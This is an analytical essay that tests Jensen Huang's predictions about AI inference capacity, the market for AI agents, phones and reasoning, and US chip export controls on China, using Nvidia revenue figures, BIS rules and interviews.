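Raw computing power is an incomplete measure of how well a chip runs inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, both of which decode depends on heavily. By this measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Agent performance per unit of raw computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold,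 which supports Huang's claim that chip speed alone understates progress.

Even growth of 4.6 times a year, which includes the effect of buying more chips, compounds to only about 2,000-fold over five years, a fiftieth of the 100,000-fold increase Huang described. The capacity estimates show no sign of the fortyfold gains per hardware generation that he was counting on.

Huang's figure is more plausible if "faster" means getting the work of a 2025 agent done for less money. His calculation included better models, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Even a ninefold fall each year would compound to a factor of 59,000 over five years, so a factor of 100,000 is quite possible by 2030. But few people will want a 2025 agent by then, and newer agents will use much of the gain for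 harder tasks and longer reasoning.

### The $50 trillion

Huang's largest figure depends on a guess about which budgets will pay for AI. He told Stratechery in May 2025 that the technology industry has always sold into IT budgets, which total about a trillion dollars a year. He argued that because AI agents and robots do work, companies will pay for them from their operations and manufacturing budgets. He put the world's combined operating and capital spending at $50 trillion, though he phrased the figure as a question.

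Nvidia's data-center sales already run at about $430 billion a year, which is 43% of Huang's figure for IT budgets and less than 1% of his $50 trillion. IT budgets also have to cover laptops, software and other expenses, so they can't fund a build-out of this size for long. Either much of the money will come from other budgets, as Huang expects, or the builders are spending too much.

Spending by AI companies can't show whether Huang's figures hold up, because investors can cover that spending for years before customers do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

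OpenAI's use of its own products is closer to what Huang had in mind. The company reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 a year, which is six times the price of Huang's imaginary agent and more than the salary of the employee the agent was meant to help. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes how fast the researchers' use of coding agents was growing.

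But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers don't pay at all. The figure is good evidence that skilled people can find a use for that much AI, though it doesn't show whether an insurance company would spend $600,000 a year on tokens for each of its analysts.

There could be enough agents for Huang's claim to hold. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. At $100,000 a year each, 100 million agents would bring in $10 trillion, a fifth of Huang's pool. At $1,000 a month, the lower of the two prices he mentioned for high-quality tokens, they would bring in $1.2 trillion, about as much as the whole IT budget.

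How much of the $50 trillion AI companies can collect therefore depends on their prices. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Customers keep much of that gain. An agent that does $500,000 worth of work for $5,000 may greatly benefit the economy, but it adds only $5,000 to the industry's income. For now, though, Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

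### Phones, applications and reasoning

Huang based his forecast about phones on a comparison with graphics. He told Stratechery in March 2023 that software that once needed a workstation costing $100,000 or more now runs on a phone, and that language models would do the same in "no more than ten years". Google put a small language model, Gemini Nano, on a phone that December. Apple followed in 2024 with a model that handles simple requests on the phone and sends harder ones to servers, much as Huang had described. These models were far smaller than the ones he used for comparison, which needed a machine costing a couple of hundred thousand dollars. But he predicted only "quite performant" smaller versions, so the forecast was cautious and has probably already come true.

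His figure of hundreds of millions of applications is harder to check, because it depends on what counts as an application. The idea goes back to September 2022, when he told Stratechery that AI "makes it possible for anybody to write software". Coding agents have made that largely true. If a script that an agent writes for someone who deletes it the same day counts as an application, the world may already have passed his number. If only applications that other people can find and install count, the baseline is the five million in the app stores. There is little reason to expect that number to grow a hundredfold, because people who can make their own tools have less need to publish them.

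The prediction about reasoning came true fastest. Thompson suggested in May 2025 that slow reasoning models might serve mainly as background agents, or to generate training data for quicker models. Huang thought they would "just be the baseline", because faster hardware would make the wait unnoticeable. Within a year he told Stratechery that reasoning had made AI reliable enough to use tools and do paid work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities have risen faster since the labs added reasoning in late 2024. The faster gains gave the labs a reason to make reasoning standard whether or not users still had to wait.

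## What became of Huang's predictions about export controls and China?

Huang was right in September 2022 that Nvidia could cope with the first limits on its sales to China, but the US government tightened them a year later. By 2025 he was warning that shutting Nvidia out of China would create a rival platform there that would spread abroad. Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly at home since then. There is much less evidence that a Chinese platform is spreading abroad, and Chinese AI labs still go to great trouble to use Nvidia's chips.

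### The first limits and the slower chips

The US government first restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, according to longform.social's account of the company's annual report. The limits covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Huang told Stratechery the next month that most Chinese customers could switch to other Nvidia products, many of which fitted the same sockets, and that the rest could apply for a licence.

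Nvidia's sales in China supported Huang's predictions for a while. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* puts the company's revenue from China at $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023 and $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% to 13% over those two years because other customers increased their orders even faster.

Nvidia kept selling to China by making slower chips. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. Nvidia permanently set fuses inside the chips to cut link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. Huang told Stratechery in March 2023 that they were slower but "still the world's best". That was fair for small systems, since link speed matters most when many chips train one model together.

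In that kind of training, each chip works through its share of the data, and then all the chips exchange results so that their copies of the model stay identical. Adding chips shortens the calculation but not the exchange. If one chip would need time C for all the calculation, and N chips need time t for the exchange, then

speed-up = C / (C/N + t)

Suppose C is 1,000 seconds, and the exchange takes half a second over fast links and one second over links half as fast.

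| Chips | Speed-up with fast links | Speed-up with slower links |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 909 |

A company with 100 chips would hardly notice the difference, while one with 10,000 would lose almost half its speed. Huang described this effect to Thompson, saying the gains from adding chips would level off sooner. Good engineers can avoid part of the delay by writing software that exchanges data while the chips are still calculating, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

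In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, stopped using link speed as a test and set a limit of 4,800 on a score calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The A800 scored about 5,000 and the H800 about 15,800, so both now needed a licence. A second test, on the score per unit of chip area, made it harder to avoid the limit by selling many small chips.

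Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,400 but had faster memory than the H100. That made it weak at training but quite good at generating tokens, where memory speed usually matters more. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too.

Huang was therefore right that the 2022 rules left "plenty of envelope," but his remark was a poor guide to later policy. Although he had assured Thompson that the limits were not meant to keep Nvidia's products out of China, the government tightened them each time Nvidia designed a chip to fit them.

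### How a rival platform would grow

Huang argued to Stratechery in May 2025 that chips already in use attract developers, whose software then increases demand for those chips. If Nvidia leaves China, he said, developers there will have to write for a competitor's chips, which would then benefit from the same cycle.

The platform then spreads through software, because Chinese labs publish many of their models for anyone to download. Huang told Patel in April 2026 that if those models run best on Chinese chips, buyers in India, the Middle East and Africa will have a reason to choose Chinese chips too. This is why he cared more about China than about the diffusion rule. When Thompson suggested that withdrawing the rule had got the government halfway to a sensible policy, Huang said it had got 10% of the way.

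Patel doubted that models tie anyone to a chip. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work and most buyers want a model that works out of the box. Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without holding back Chinese rivals. Huang said a driver can change car brands in a day, while computing platforms such as x86 and Arm, the two main CPU families, are very hard to replace.

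That last reply also counts against his forecast. If platforms are so hard to replace, Chinese developers will be slow to give up CUDA even under a ban, and Huawei will struggle to win customers in countries where CUDA is already established. Huawei would also need spare chips to export.

### Huang's figures

The H20 write-off was smaller than Huang said. He told Thompson it was $5.5 billion, which was Nvidia's estimate from April 2025. Nvidia ultimately booked a charge of $4.5 billion, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report for fiscal 2026.

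His figure of $15 billion in lost sales is plausible. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 revenue in a single quarter, according to Alpha Spread's summary, *Q1-2026 Earnings Call* (2025). At that rate, $15 billion is a little under six months of lost H20 sales. Nvidia's executive pay plan implies a similar rate. The new H20 controls automatically lowered the plan's top revenue goal for fiscal 2026 from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

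But Nvidia took in $215.9 billion that year, well above even the original goal. Supply was short and cloud companies had sold out of computing capacity, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 investor call. With demand that high, Nvidia could use some of the production capacity meant for China to supply other customers, so its net loss was probably smaller than the lost Chinese orders.

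Huang's figure of $50 billion a year is an estimate of the whole Chinese market. H20 sales of $8 billion a quarter would have come to $32 billion a year. To get much closer to $50 billion, Nvidia would have had to get permission to sell better chips and win most of the orders in competition with Huawei. Even the full $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter, is now less than a tenth of Nvidia's forecast revenue.

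The 50% figure is the least reliable, because Huang uses it for different groups. He told Thompson in 2025 that half the world's AI researchers "are Chinese", and a few minutes later that half of developers are in the Chinese market. As Huang acknowledged, many of those researchers work in America, at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an export ban doesn't take them off Nvidia's platform. His argument depends on how many developers work in China, which the number of Chinese researchers worldwide doesn't measure.

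### Washington relents and Beijing refuses

BIS announced the withdrawal of the diffusion rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. The same day, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. The warning gives foreign buyers a reason to avoid Huawei however good its chips are, so weak Huawei exports wouldn't by themselves prove Huang wrong.

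The government began issuing H20 licences that summer, in July according to Fortune (2025) or in August according to Nvidia's annual report. Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s under those licences, less than 1% of what it had expected to sell in one quarter. VectorShift's summary attributes the missing orders to politics and to growing competition in China.

In February 2026 the U.S. government went further and licensed small shipments of the H200, a full-strength Hopper chip with more than six times the H20's score. The chips must pass through the United States for inspection, which makes them subject to a 25% import tariff. By May, BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

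Nvidia has stopped counting on data-center compute revenue from China. Its forecasts in February, May and August 2026 all assumed none. Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that the November forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 also assumed none.

Complying with American export rules may have got Nvidia into trouble in China. According to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of the annual report, Chinese antitrust regulators have made preliminary findings against the company over the weaker chips it sold there to comply with them.

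Huang told Stratechery in March 2026 that "of course" China wanted to develop its own technology. That complicates his case that American controls lost Nvidia the Chinese market, since Beijing might have kept Nvidia out anyway to help Huawei. Huang answers that Chinese companies moved fast while Nvidia was away. On that account, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers and time they needed, and Beijing can now turn Nvidia down. But the H20 ban had lasted only about three months when licences resumed, which is very little time to build a chip industry. His explanation is more plausible if one counts from the first controls in 2022.

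### Revenue by country

Nvidia's figures for China are hard to interpret because the company began assigning revenue by customers' headquarters instead of billing addresses in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. According to The Energy Mag, Nvidia believes its direct customers' headquarters are a better guide to where its business is. In *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, Nvidia applies the new method to earlier years. Customers based in China and Hong Kong brought in $12.3 billion in fiscal 2024, $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025 and $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Their share of revenue fell from 19% in fiscal 2025 to 9% in fiscal 2026.

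The new figure for fiscal 2025 is $7.9 billion higher than the old one, so Chinese companies must have made large purchases through addresses outside China. These purchases aren't evidence of smuggling, because the total includes gaming cards and other products that needed no licence.

Neither method shows how much Nvidia computing Chinese labs use. The new method counts a sale as Chinese if a server maker based in Hong Kong buys chips and sells the finished machines in Europe, but not if a Malaysian cloud company buys chips and rents them to a lab in Beijing. Figures for the latest quarter did not come out with the November results because Nvidia said it would file its full quarterly report some weeks late (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

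### Did the controls build up China's chipmakers?

Huang's best evidence is the success of his Chinese competitors. He told Stratechery in 2026 that Huawei had had the best year in its history and that five or six Chinese AI chipmakers had gone public. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Cambricon, another Chinese AI chipmaker, had become the most expensive stock in China. Nvidia warned investors at the time that it could be shut out of the country's data centers entirely.

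Chinese models have also stayed strong. Huang praised DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. He had told Thompson in 2025 that there was "no question" American restrictions spurred Chinese researchers on.

But China wanted its own chips long before the controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei launched the Ascend 910, a processor for training AI models, in 2019. Huang said in the same 2025 interview that he had "fully expected China to be there every step of the way." The controls probably sped up a change already under way by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. How much they sped it up is unknown, and most of Huang's argument depends on that.

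Huang was inconsistent about how far the change had gone. He told Patel that China's open models are built on Nvidia's platform today, and called it a fact. Later he said the policy had already forced China's AI developers to focus on Chinese chips.

### Do the controls hold China back?

Patel's main argument for the controls was that with more computing power, a Chinese lab might have built a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview earlier, and could have run far more copies of it to attack American systems. The model, announced that month, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic had withheld it from the public so that companies could fix them first. Patel said that by some estimates China could make only a tenth as much computing power as the United States had, because it can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

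Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing that China already had. China has abundant energy and empty data centers with power connected, so it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its chip factories are stuck at the older 7-nanometre process, but he said chips of that class are "essentially Hopper", which labs used to train most of today's models.

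Huang's other claims weaken this argument. He also told Patel that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is 50 times better, mostly through design and software. Even if that is a best case, a Chinese lab with Hopper-class chips would need many of them to keep up. In Taipei, he had argued that inefficient chips are uncompetitive even where power is plentiful, because data centers cost so much to build. That is consistent with what he told Patel only if China has enough empty data centers that a lab doesn't need to build new ones.

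Patel also saw a tension between Huang's claims that Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang answered that people take the only choice they have. He said Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program, and resisted Patel's point that better chips also provide more computing power. But if Nvidia's chips save Chinese engineers months of work, selling them still helps Chinese labs.

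The two men were closer on policy than they sounded. Huang agreed that the United States should have the best chips, the most chips and the first chance to buy them, and said nobody wanted to ship everything to China. They disagreed over whether selling China a somewhat weaker chip does more for American influence than for Chinese capabilities. Huang never really weighed one against the other. When asked whether more computing for China had a potential downside, he named the downside of losing the Chinese market, and he proposed dialogue with Chinese researchers as the remedy for dangerous uses of AI.

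### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is a problem for both sides of this argument. Smuggled Nvidia chips add to China's computing power, which the controls are supposed to limit. They also run CUDA, so the developers who use them stay on the platform that Huang says the controls are driving them away from.

Huang testified about chip exports to China before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that advanced chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using others located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China. Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to the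 Singapore company Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

Huang said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Huang's admission is hard to reconcile with his statement to Patel in April that China has plenty of chips, because people don't usually take legal risks to smuggle in something they can easily buy at home.

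Renting doesn't require bringing chips into China. A company in Malaysia can buy the hardware, and a lab in Beijing can use it over the internet. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

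Moonshot, the lab that makes Kimi, reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia's chips abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes this to unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Huang cites Kimi as proof of China's strength, and Moonshot seems to think that Chinese chips can't yet replace Nvidia's.

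### Evidence that would settle it

The remote-access rule is the best test so far, if the government enforces it. If Chinese labs keep releasing strong models on schedule and train them on Huawei's chips, Huang will have been right that controls push developers off CUDA without holding China back. If releases slow and the labs keep looking for ways to get Nvidia hardware, his critics will have the better case. The outcome could also be mixed, with slower releases for a year or two and a stronger Huawei afterwards.

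Beijing could provide another test by approving H200 imports. Large orders would suggest that Chinese companies had bought Huawei's chips only because they couldn't get better ones, and that they still depended on CUDA. If they were free to buy Nvidia's chips and still chose Huawei's, Huawei's platform would be a real rival. If Beijing kept refusing imports, that would show how much it is willing to give up to support its own chipmakers, but not whether American controls made it so determined to support them.

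Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Such a release would be easy to spot, but it would show only that Chinese developers had begun to favour Chinese hardware for their models. For Huang's forecast of a spread abroad to come true, data-center operators in places like India or the Gulf would also have to choose Huawei when they could have bought Nvidia.
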